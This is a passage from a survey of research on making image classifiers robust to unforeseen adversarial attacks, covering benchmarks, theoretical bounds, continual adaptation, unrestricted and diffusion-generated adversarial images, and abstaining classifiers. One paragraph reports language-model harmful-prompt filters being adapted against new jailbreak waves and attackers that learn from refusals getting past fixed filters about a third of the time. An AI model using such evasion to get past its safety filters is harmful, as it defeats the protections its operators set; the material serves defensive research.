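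The score is the average of the eight robust accuracies at medium strength, not divided by a specialist's accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a study to check that people could still recognise the pictures at that strength.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Average over eight attacks | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% (JPEG, kaleidoscope) |
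| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% (kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% (kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge, no adversarial training | 86.3% | 17.7% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 25.8% | 8.1% (kaleidoscope) |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.2% (snow) |

The full results for ConvNeXt-V2-huge, a large convolutional network, are far more uneven than its average suggests.

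| Elastic | Kaleidoscope | Glitch | Gabor | Wood | Pixel | Snow | JPEG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42.5% | 24.3% | 23.8% | 22.2% | 21.2% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 17.7% |

An attacker who can choose the JPEG attack succeeds essentially every time, so the network's union robustness is about zero.

A single attack can also determine which training method scores better. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as a stronger baseline than ℓ∞ training because a ResNet-50 averaged 13.9% across eight attacks with ℓ2 training and 10.0% with ℓ∞ training. But the ℓ2-trained network scored 39.7% on the JPEG attack, while the ℓ∞-trained network scored 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ2-trained network averaged 10.2% and the ℓ∞-trained network 10.4%, so the advantage of ℓ2 training here comes entirely from JPEG.

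DINOv2's result is more surprising, because it had the best average and the highest minimum in the table without any adversarial training. It learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images. Progress in ordinary image recognition seems to have improved robustness to unforeseen attacks as a side effect. Among ConvNeXt networks with 198 million parameters, for example, the first version scored 10.6% and the second 19.1%. Ordinary training has had no such effect on robustness inside the norm ball, where both ConvNeXt-V2 networks in the published results scored 0.0%. However, such a large image collection probably includes snow and badly compressed pictures, so these attacks may be more familiar to DINOv2 than to a network trained on ImageNet alone.

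Some training methods also raised scores. On a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, adding PixMix, which blends training images with abstract patterns, to ℓ∞ adversarial training raised the score from 37.3% to 45.1% and also improved accuracy without attack. PixMix without adversarial training scored 15.0%. On 100 ImageNet classes, perceptual adversarial training scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-based training.

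These figures describe the models of 2023. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) report newer scores on the same eight core attacks, using CIFAR-10, in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. Their ℓ∞-trained network averages 51.4% over the eight, but this is not comparable with DINOv2's 27.7% because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. The network's union robustness over these eight attacks together with ℓ2, ℓ∞, pixel flow and recolouring was 1.3%. Their best alternative, which penalised the network for changing its output under random noise, reached 8.4%, still below the 10% that a model would score by giving the same answer for every image. Nearly all the improvement in individual scores came from pixel flow and recolouring, and the average over the eight core attacks fell slightly, to 50.8%.

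Neither version of the benchmark supports a statistical estimate of robustness to future attacks. That would require a random sample of the attacks people will use, but Kaufmann and colleagues chose the core attacks for diversity and effectiveness. A low score shows that a model fails against some attacks its designers did not prepare for. A high score is weaker evidence of robustness to unforeseen attacks, and it becomes weaker still as designers grow familiar with the eight attacks.

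### A bound based on the network's features

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, looked for a property of the network that limits the damage from an attack it has never met. They define the problem more narrowly. The defender trains on a source attack space S, and the attacker uses a target space T that contains S and more. They treat the network as a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, followed by a classifier g. The variation of h on an attack space N is

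V(h, N) = average over x of [ max of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ over x₁ and x₂ in N(x) ]

This is the furthest apart that an attacker can push the features of two versions of the same image, averaged over images. Suppose that the output of g changes by at most σ times any change in the features, and the loss by at most ρ times any change in the output. Then

worst-case loss on T − worst-case loss on S ≤ ρσ · V(h, T)

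where both losses are averages over images. To prove this, take the most damaging input in T(x) and the most damaging input in S(x). Both lie in T(x), so their features are no further apart than the maximum in the definition of V. Multiplying that distance by σ and ρ limits the difference in loss, and averaging over x gives the bound. If ρσ is 1, the loss on S is 0.5 and the variation on T is 0.3, the loss on T is at most 0.8.

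The bound limits only the gap between the two losses. A network with constant features has no variation and no gap, but it is useless, so training must also keep the loss on S low.

A harder problem is that the defender does not know T and cannot measure V(h, T). Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal therefore assume an expansion function s, which limits the variation on T in terms of the variation on S:

V(h, T) ≤ s( V(h, S) ) for every h the network could learn

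The assumption that an expansion function exists connects known attacks to unknown ones, but it can be false. If S(x) contains only x itself, the variation on S is always 0, however large it is on T. If S contains only changes of brightness, a network's output could be unaffected by brightness and still change greatly under warping.

The researchers proved that an expansion function exists for norm balls when the features are linear and not vastly more sensitive in some directions than in others. In the simplest case, doubling the radius of a ball doubles the variation. For neural networks, they have only measurements. They computed the variation of 315 saved copies of small networks for each source attack, and a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. These measurements cover only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, and an untested network could lie above the line. They also acknowledge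 that the bound can be quite loose.

The bound suggests a training method, variation regularisation, which adds a penalty to adversarial training:

minimise the average of [ max of the loss over S(x) + λ · max of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ over x₁ and x₂ in S(x) ]

The defender computes both terms using only the source attack. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 as the source attack. Each column after the second gives the accuracy when the attacker can use either the source attack or the one named.

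| Network | Without attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 12/255 | ℓ2, 1 | Pixel flow | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-18 with penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 85.9% | 49.9% | 28.7% | 20.9% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 with penalty | 72.7% | 49.9% | 35.1% | 22.3% | 25.3% | 14.7% |

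Union robustness improved a lot in relative terms, mainly because the networks withstood pixel flow better, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by 10 to 13 percentage points. The penalty did little against the larger ℓ2 changes. All these tests count the original label as correct, so they could not detect a network that had learned to ignore changes that should alter the label.

The penalty combined well with perceptual adversarial training. With a tight limit on LPIPS distance, adding the penalty raised union robustness over ℓ∞, ℓ2, pixel flow and recolouring from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered accuracy on unattacked images by only 1.5 percentage points. With a limit twice as wide, perceptual training alone reached 27.8%, and the penalty added one percentage point.

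### Learning by querying an attacker

A defender who cannot describe an attack space may still be able to test models against someone who knows it. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) analyses what a defender can learn this way. The defender has examples with binary labels and a fixed class H of models, and can query a perfect attack oracle. Given a model and an example (x, y), the oracle either confirms that the model is right on every input in T(x), the set of inputs the attacker can substitute for x, or returns one that the model gets wrong.

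The main theorem assumes that some model in H correctly classifies every input in T(x) for essentially every example x. This assumption excludes conflicts like the one Tramèr and Boneh constructed, in which attackers make inputs from opposite classes indistinguishable.

The number of queries depends on the Littlestone dimension of H, written lit(H). In the setting that defines it, a learner sees inputs one at a time, predicts each label and is then told the right one. If some model in H fits all the labels, lit(H) is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force the best possible learner to make. For example, if H contains 1,024 thresholds on a line, a learner can always predict the label given by at least half of the thresholds that fit the labels so far. Each mistake then rules out at least half of those thresholds, so the learner makes at most 10 mistakes.

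The simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, uses such a learner as follows.

1. Start with the learner's first model.
2. Go through the training examples and query the oracle about each one.
3. Whenever the oracle returns an input x′ that the model gets wrong, give the learner x′ with the original label y and let it update the model.
4. Repeat until the model gets through all the examples without an error.

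Every input the oracle returns is a mistake by the learner, and the robust model assumed to exist in H labels all these inputs correctly. The learner can therefore make at most lit(H) mistakes before the algorithm stops. The final model depends only on the few training examples that led to mistakes. All the other examples act much like a test set that the model has passed, which is why it should also do well on new examples. To reach a robust error rate of at most r, with a probability of failure of at most p, the algorithm needs

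examples = constant × ( lit(H) + log(1/p) ) / r
queries = examples × lit(H)

With lit(H) = 10 and both r and p at 1%, the formulas give about 1,460 examples and 14,600 queries, each multiplied by the constant. Neither formula includes the size or shape of T. A more elaborate algorithm can use far fewer examples when lit(H) is large, but its number of queries grows exponentially with other measures of the complexity of H.

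If lit(H) is infinite, no finite number of queries is enough for every attack space. This restriction is serious because it applies even to thresholds on a continuous line, where an opponent can keep halving the remaining interval indefinitely. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) avoids this restriction for some classes by giving the learner a list of candidate attack spaces that includes the true one. It also shows that some classes can be learned without any queries, but only if the model may decline to answer.

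The learner in these theorems is not given the attack space T, but Montasser and colleagues point out that someone must program T into the oracle, and that perfect search is generally infeasible even for simple attack spaces. They also proved a result for imperfect attackers such as PGD. The learner keeps updating until one model survives enough attacks in a row, and that model is likely to withstand future attacks from the same attacker, though a stronger attacker may still defeat it. The result therefore offers a general way to turn a known attack into a defence, but it does not guarantee protection against attacks that nobody has built.

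Their other result covers arbitrary attackers, including ones that change their methods. If the defender sees every successful attack, learns its correct label and updates the model, the number of successful attacks is at most lit(H). This follows immediately because each successful attack is a mistake by the learner.

For neural networks, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has at most 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so the halving argument allows up to 32 million successful attacks. No computer could take a vote among that many networks. The result also assumes that one of them is perfectly robust, but it does change the aim from preventing every attack to limiting how many succeed.

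### Adversarial resilience

In a 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues proposed making recovery from new attacks an explicit goal. They doubted that one fixed model could withstand every attack, because no defence on MultiRobustBench did well against the worst attack and new attack types keep appearing. They call a defence adversarially resilient if it keeps errors low on known attacks, limits the damage from a new one and recovers quickly. The definition has three error thresholds and a time limit Δt.

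| When | Attacks the model faces | Highest permitted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| At the moment a new attack appears | All earlier attacks | δk |
| At the moment a new attack appears | Earlier attacks and the new one | δu |
| Once Δt has passed | Earlier attacks and the new one | δk |
| Always | None | δc |

The threshold δu is at least as high as δk, because a model will usually do worse against an attack it has not yet trained on. The error rate can be an average over attacks, the worst case for each image, or the worst case over sequences of attacks. Dai and colleagues think the two worst-case measures are more realistic for security.

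In this setting the defender sees only the inputs that arrive after deployment. It does not know their correct labels, what they looked like before the attacker changed them, or how the attack works. Dai and colleagues therefore also define an easier problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender at some point learns the new attack space. This could happen when researchers publish an attack or the defender's security team discovers one. The defender can then run the attack on its own labelled training images.

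The attacker may know an attack before the defender does, so the game has a separate list of known attack spaces for each side. While the attacker's list includes an attack space that the defender's does not, the error rate may be as high as δu. It may stay that high for Δt after the defender learns of the attack, and must then fall to δk.

The requirement on δu brings back the original problem, because a defender can guarantee staying below δu against every possible new attack only if δu is close to 100% or some assumption restricts the possible attacks. A resilient model needs less robustness to unforeseen attacks, but it still needs some.

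### Fine-tuning as new attacks arrive

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues built the first defence designed for continual adaptive robustness. They train a network against one attack and fine-tune it for ten epochs whenever a new one arrives. Both stages include a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's class scores h(x) from their values on the unaltered image:

penalty = λ · average over x of [ max of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ over x′ in T(x) ]

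The justification resembles the earlier bound but does not require one attack space to contain the other. If neither of two attacks can move the scores far from their original values, the losses under both must be close to the loss without attack, and so close to each other. However, the penalty limits only the effect of the attack used in training. The bound also depends on the other attack's effect on the scores, which the penalty may not reduce.

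On CIFAR-10, the network was first trained against ℓ2 changes, and then pixel flow, ℓ∞ changes and recolouring were introduced one at a time. Fine-tuning used all the attacks known so far, with more frequent training on those the network resisted poorly. This extends Croce and Hein's method to other attack types. The table gives the share of images on which the new attack or any earlier one succeeds.

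| New attack | Error rate when it arrives | Error rate after fine-tuning | Time for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flow | Between 52% and 69% | 44.2% | 3.5 hours |
| ℓ∞ | About 85% | 64.3% | 2.9 hours |
| Recolouring | 64.5% | 65.1% | 3.4 hours |

Suppose the thresholds are δk = 50%, δu = 75% and δc = 15%, with four hours for each repair. The defence meets all of them for pixel flow. It fails when the ℓ∞ attack is introduced, and its overall error rate never falls back below 50%. Fine-tuning on recolouring does not reduce the overall error rate, since the network already handles that attack fairly well. The error rate on unaltered images stays below 15% throughout.

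The penalty helped most before the network was first fine-tuned on a new attack, raising the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy under pixel flow from 2.1% to 48.2%. But robustness to unforeseen attacks can also fall as the network adapts. Fine-tuning on pixel flow lowered accuracy under the still unknown ℓ∞ attack from 34.0% to 15.4%, which is why accuracy was so low when that attack was introduced.

Fine-tuning's main advantage over retraining is speed. The whole fine-tuning sequence took 27 hours, including 17 for initial training, and gave 34.9% union robustness. Training a new network on the worst of all four attacks gave 37.4% but took 61 hours. Retraining with one random attack per batch took 13 hours and gave 30.8%. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results than fine-tuning, and the researchers leave open which approach is best.

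### Forgetting earlier attacks

A network trained on a new attack may lose its robustness to old ones, so an attacker could succeed by returning to an old method. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues measured this loss by fine-tuning a network only on the newest attack, without the penalty. Its accuracy under pixel flow was 54.5% after training on that attack, 11.2% after training on ℓ∞ changes, and 3.9% after then training on recolouring. Union robustness over the four attacks ended at 2.5%.

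Training on all known attacks and using the penalty largely prevented this. Accuracy under pixel flow fell only from 65.1% to 58.5% over the same period. However, the defender has to keep every earlier attack procedure, and each round of fine-tuning has to cover more of them.

Other methods try to adapt with less data or separate what the network learns about each attack. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) adapts to each new attack from a few examples and without storing many old ones. Its performance levelled off as attacks accumulated, which might mean that training on enough varied attacks prepares a model for later ones. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) divides the work among specialised parts of a network and chooses between them for each input. It reports the best results so far on several sequences of attacks, including on full ImageNet,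 but still describes forgetting as an obstacle to lasting robustness.

The same need for updates appears outside image recognition. *REPLICANT* (2026) trained malware detectors against an attacker with a limited set of ways to edit a program, then gave the attacker new ones in stages. With the original set, two attacks succeeded 8.7% and 14.6% of the time against the better of two detectors. Both detectors became less robust as the attacker's options grew. The better one remained more robust than the other against the first attack and was about as robust as the other against the second.

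For language models, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates a filter for harmful prompts whenever it detects an unfamiliar kind of prompt. The filter reached its best performance on a new wave of attacks after a median of two update steps, and its performance on familiar prompts changed by at most 0.4%. The experiment restarted from the same saved filter for each wave, so it did not test whether a filter that had adapted to ten waves would still stop the first.

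Attackers also adapt. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) found that fixed filters stopped nearly all attempts when the attack did not change, but failed on about one in three once the attacker could learn from refusals.

### Poisoned updates and harm before the repair

If a defence learns from the inputs it receives, attackers can submit inputs that corrupt its next update, so that the model starts to reject harmless files or accept a particular malicious one. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite evidence that existing methods for adapting a model during use are vulnerable to it. Continual adaptive robustness avoids the problem because the defender trains only on its own images, altered by an attack it understands. But someone first has to work out the attack space from a handful of suspicious inputs, and if they get it wrong, the model will train against the wrong attack.

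Having people label suspicious inputs would help, but it takes time, and any detector that selects which inputs they see must itself be robust. Malware analysts already work roughly this way. *More Is Never Less* (2026) tests a malware detector over 30 months, retraining it every month on newly labelled samples. It runs attacks both with and without the altered programs in the training updates. Comparing the two shows whether attackers can only evade the detector or can also damage it through its training. Most tests of resilience on images do not make this distinction, because they give the defender the attack itself.

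Some attacks succeed before the defender can repair the model, even if the repair is perfect. Suppose that attackers make 1,000 attempts a day, a new method works 70% of the time, the defender takes ten days to notice and the repair takes three hours. About 7,000 attacks succeed before the defender notices and about 88 during the repair. Halving the repair time would prevent about 44 successful attacks, while noticing a day earlier would prevent 700. If the repaired model still fails 50% of the time, as δk allowed in the example above, 500 attacks a day will continue to succeed.

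Research on continual adaptive robustness has concentrated on repairing defences after the defender learns of an attack. Its definition measures time from that point, so a defence can satisfy every condition while an undiscovered attack works for months. The broader definition of resilience measures time from when the attack first appears, which is stricter and much harder to meet.

The value of recovering quickly after an attack depends on the attacker's goal. A spammer needs a method that keeps working, so a filter that recovers within a day can make spam unprofitable. Dai and colleagues also list face authentication among the uses for resilience. An update can stop the next phone thief from using the same trick, but it doesn't help the owner of the first stolen phone.

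## Unrestricted inputs and classifiers that may abstain

Most of the attacks described so far begin with an ordinary input and change it. The widest attack space has no starting input and allows anything with a clear right answer. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, defined it for images. Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people, and let c(x) be the label people give to x. An unrestricted adversarial example for a model f is any member of

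{ x in O : f(x) ≠ c(x) }

This set includes perturbed images that still look realistic, images drawn from scratch, and unaltered photographs that the model gets wrong.

When attacks are confined to a norm ball, the correct label comes from the starting image, and the limit on distance keeps that label valid. A tester who asks people to label the submitted image needs neither a starting image nor a distance limit. But these human judges then become part of the definition, because without them an attacker could submit static and claim it shows a bird. Gilmer and colleagues' unconstrained class differs in that it also admits inputs with no clear correct label.

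*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) estimated that the norm balls of radius 16/255 around 40,152 ImageNet test images contain at most 1 in 10^4,494 of all possible images. The paper's formula actually gives about 1 in 10^47,354. Nearly all possible images are static that no judge would accept, so the comparison is less striking than it looks.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

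Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which classifiers decide whether an image shows a bird or a bicycle. They wanted a task that people can do reliably on any image and that ordinary networks already do perfectly on normal photographs, but that nobody could solve with hand-written rules.

A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". To qualify, the model must classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images and make no mistakes on those it classifies. Attackers receive the model's parameters and all its code, and each team may submit up to ten images a day. At least three people label each image, which counts only if all of them are certain that it shows one class and not the other. The defence loses if the model misclassifies even one such image, but there is no penalty for abstaining on an attacker's image.

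The organisers planned to publish the attacks every week and to require each new defence to withstand all earlier attacks. Half the prize money would go to the first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days after the organisers offered a prize for breaking it.

The attack space is narrower than the word "unrestricted" suggests, because the bird or bicycle has to fill at least half of the image, with no part hidden or cut off, and can't be a toy or a painting. These rules exclude a bicycle half hidden by a parked car, which a self-driving car would have to recognise.

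### What became of the contest

The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks: a grid search over rotations and shifts, and two black-box attacks that change pixels within a limit. The contest's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists each model's accuracy when it may abstain on 20% of the images.

| Model | No attack | Rotations and shifts | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
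|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Undefended, trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADES, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score here is weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues showed that a useless defence could stop both pixel attacks by adding random noise to the image and rounding the output probabilities to 0 or 1. The noise keeps moving the boundary that the ℓ2 attack tries to follow, and the rounding hides the small changes in probability that the ℓ∞ attack measures. The researchers had planned the open contest because they expected such tricks.

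The TRADES entry used a form of adversarial training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports attacks by the entry's designers on a model trained this way, using the contest's images. The altered bicycles had obvious features of birds, and the altered birds had features of bicycles. If an attack can fool a model only by making the picture ambiguous, it will fail the requirement that the judges be unanimous.

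The full contest apparently never opened. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were checking the December entry and "preparing to launch", according to a copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms. The code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's listing *unrestricted adversarial examples*, which was updated in December 2025. The organisers do not seem to have publicly explained why the contest did not open. One possible obstacle, though this is a guess, is that the plan required them to pay several judges for every image and to staff a review board for as long as the contest ran.

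### Drawing adversarial images from scratch

An attacker who needs new images can use a generative model, a network that produces images like those it was trained on. Song and colleagues used a generator g(z, y), which turns a list of random numbers z and a class y into a picture of that class. Their attack uses the following steps to make a picture of a 3 that a classifier labels as an 8.

1. Draw a random starting list z₀.
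2. Adjust z by gradient descent to make the classifier more confident that g(z, 3) is an 8.
3. Throughout the search, penalise z for moving far from z₀, so that different starting lists give different pictures.
4. Also penalise pictures that a second classifier, trained along with the generator, does not recognise as a 3.
5. Show the result to five people and take a majority vote.

The second classifier is a cheap substitute for the human judges. The table compares this attack with perturbation attacks on the same defended networks. For the two certified networks, the middle column gives the highest success rate the certificate allows.

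| Defended network | Perturbation attack | Images from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), first certified network, ε = 0.1 | At most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Digits (MNIST), second certified network, ε = 0.1 | At most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Digits (MNIST), adversarially trained | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN), adversarially trained | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Faces (CelebA), adversarially trained | 20.5% | 91.1% |

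The certificates remain valid because they cover only small changes to given images. The columns also measure different things. Every generated image in the certified experiments fooled the network by construction, so the last column gives the share of these images that people labeled as intended. People rejected 13.4% and 11.2% of them, and the failure rates in the other experiments were between 9% and 16%. Rejections were uneven across digits, with about half of the images rejected for the digit 1.

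The search covers only images the generator can produce, so a network that passes it could still fail on a photograph unlike any of them.

### Diffusion models and human checks

Recent attacks use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture emerges. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) steers this process with a text prompt, such as "goldfish", and a wrong label. After a denoising step, the program computes the direction in which to change the picture to make the classifier more confident in the wrong label. It averages this direction with those from earlier steps and changes the picture slightly that way. It stops making these changes once the classifier is fooled and resumes if later denoising undoes the effect. The same method can start from a photograph by running the denoising backwards to find noise that would produce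 it.

VENOM fools undefended classifiers nearly 100% of the time when the attacker has full access to them. But the prompt is an unreliable label for the generated picture. The image generator drew the wrong thing for words such as "drake" and "black widow", so Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues kept only 466 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Even with those labels and no attack, a standard classifier agreed with the prompt on just 72% of the pictures. Without a judge, it is impossible to tell how many of the other 28% were the generator's errors and how many were the classifier's. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues measured picture quality with automatic scores, and report that an earlier method, SD-NAE, often gives images that people would not accept. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) adds that SD-NAE's high-confidence errors come mainly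 from pictures too distorted to recognise, which would not count under the contest's rules.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reports a large human study of attacks that alter photographs without a limit on pixel changes. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ImageNet network. The 346 participants rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), with a different group rating each attack.

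| Attack | Method | Fooled the network | Rating of altered images | Rating of real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | Recolours regions in typical colours | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

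Fazlija and colleagues set the threshold for an imperceptible attack at a difference of less than 0.2 between the two ratings, but the smallest difference was 1.1. The attack that fooled the network most often also looked the most altered, while the most natural-looking one seldom worked. The attacks probably had to make larger changes than they would against an ordinary network, because the target was robust.

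The participants judged whether an image looked altered, not what it showed. Many of these images might have passed the contest's judges, since a bicycle in odd colours is still a bicycle. The ratings matter more for an attacker who has to avoid suspicion.

### What abstention changes

A model that may abstain has to be right only when it answers, while one that must always answer has to be right about every clear image anyone could produce, including kinds it has never seen. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that mishears who should receive a private message. If the assistant is unsure, it can ask, and the mistake does no harm. Abstention helps only where such a fallback exists. It also lets attackers overwhelm the people who handle refused cases by sending a flood of strange inputs.

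The model's own confidence is not enough to decide when to abstain, since networks are often very confident in blatant errors. Also, if a rule examines each input separately, an attacker who finds one error that it lets through can submit that input again and again.

### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Perturbations* that a model can overcome this weakness if it receives a whole batch of test inputs before answering any of them. The learner has n labelled training examples and a class C of possible models. An attacker who knows everything about the training takes n ordinary test inputs and replaces any number of them with arbitrary inputs. The learner then receives the batch without labels and decides which inputs to answer.

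The guarantee assumes that the correct labelling belongs to C and stays the same after training. It also requires C to have a finite VC dimension d, which is the largest number of points that models in C can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, d is 2 because an interval can pick out any subset of two points but can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

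Their algorithm, Rejectron, runs as follows.

1. Train a model h that fits all the training examples.
2. Find another model in C that also fits them all but disagrees with h on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, refuse every input on which they differ, and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer whatever remains.

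Suppose the correct label is positive only inside some interval, and the training examples are positive from 3 to 7 and negative below 1 and above 9. The training data don't determine the label of 8. If 5% of the batch lies near 8 and ε is 2%, some interval that fits the training data will label those inputs differently from h, so Rejectron abstains on them. If only one input in 10,000 lies near 8, the algorithm may label it incorrectly.

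The proof that errors are rare is short. The correct labelling is itself a model in C that fits the training data. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch among the inputs still to be answered, the correct labelling would disagree with it there, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Each round refuses more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Refusals of ordinary inputs are also rare because Rejectron never refuses a training example, and ordinary test inputs come from the same source. With a probability of failure of at most p, the share of wrong answers and the share of the original test inputs that the algorithm would refuse are both at most

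ε = √( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/p)

With d = 10, a million examples and p = 1%, ε is about 2%. The defender can trade errors against refusals of ordinary inputs. Cutting errors to 1% raises the limit on these refusals to about 4%, and cutting them to 0.1% raises it to about 42%.

There is no such limit on refusals of the attacker's inputs. If the attacker replaces 60% of the batch, the algorithm may refuse all of the replaced inputs. This is the right outcome for spam, but a hospital whose patients suddenly have a new disease might get no answers about those patients. The error rate is also a share of the whole batch, including refused inputs. If the algorithm refuses 90% of the inputs and gets 2% of the batch wrong, a fifth of the answers it gives are wrong.

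The result covers simple classes, such as thresholds on a continuous line, that the query-based guarantee of Montasser and colleagues could not, but it needs much more data than ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes the number of examples must grow with d/ε² instead of d/ε, and that the learner needs that many test inputs as well as training examples. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for neural networks, the formula's limit falls below 100% only with more than about 53 million examples. The guarantee also weakens if no model in C is perfect. If the best one has an error rate of 2%, no algorithm can guarantee that both errors and refusals stay below 5%.

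Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on eight handwritten letters. Their attacker took one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 copies to the batch, changing a single pixel slightly in each. A simplified algorithm trained a model to tell the batch from the training data and refused inputs that clearly belonged only to the batch. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and refused few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a leading method that judges each input separately, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.8% in the adversarial test. Thousands of near-identical copies are easy to notice, so an attacker who submitted many different errors, each only once, would be a harder test.

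The guarantee is also weaker than the contest's standard. An error rate of 2% on a million inputs permits 20,000 successful attacks, while the contest allowed none. And a phone can't wait for a million attempts before deciding whether to unlock. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a website could instead classify images as they arrive and run the algorithm daily to find those it should have blocked.

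### Detecting attacks and classifying them

Many proposed defences try to detect adversarial examples one at a time, rather than in a batch, and abstain on those they detect. Researchers widely considered detection easier than correct classification. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that this advantage is limited when the attack space is a ball.

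A detector is robust at x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the same label or declines to answer. The theorem shows that any such detector can be turned into a classifier that always answers and is robust up to distance ε/2 on at least as large a share of inputs. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier works as follows.

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it answers, return that answer.
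2. If it declines, search for any input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ on which the detector does answer, and return that answer.

Suppose x̂ lies within ε/2 of an original input x at which the detector is robust. The search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector outputs a label for it. Any x′ the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and within that distance the detector never outputs a wrong label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

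Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε. The detector abstains whenever the classifier would give a different answer for some input within ε/2. It also abstains on some unaltered inputs, so its accuracy on unaltered inputs can fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

No known method can do step 2, a search over a neural network's inputs, both exactly and at a practical speed. The theorem therefore does not give a usable classifier, and a fast detector might exist even if no equally fast classifier does. But the construction needs no further training data. Tramèr argues that current robust classifiers seem to be limited more by lack of data than by lack of computing power, so a detector is suspect if it implies a classifier with record-breaking robustness, even a slow one.

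By this test, 12 of 14 published detectors had implausible results. For example, one had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. This would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier had 30% at that distance. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them. Certified results, which weak attacks cannot inflate, fit the theorem closely. A certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at twice that distance, 8/255.

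### Whether the two results conflict

Rejectron's guarantee for arbitrary inputs is compatible with Tramèr's theorem, which limits how much abstention can help. Tramèr's detector has to avoid wrong answers on every input in the ball around x, whereas Rejectron has to avoid them only on the inputs in the batch, and it selects which to refuse after receiving them. If Rejectron were used in Tramèr's construction, the search in step 2 could land on an input outside the batch, where h may be wrong and nothing made the algorithm refuse. The construction would then fail, so the guarantee does not yield a robust classifier.

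Goldwasser and colleagues also make the problem easier by assuming a simple class of models, a large batch of inputs and a tolerance for some errors. A defender who has to answer each input as it arrives has no batch, and can expect abstention to roughly double the distance over which the classifier is robust.

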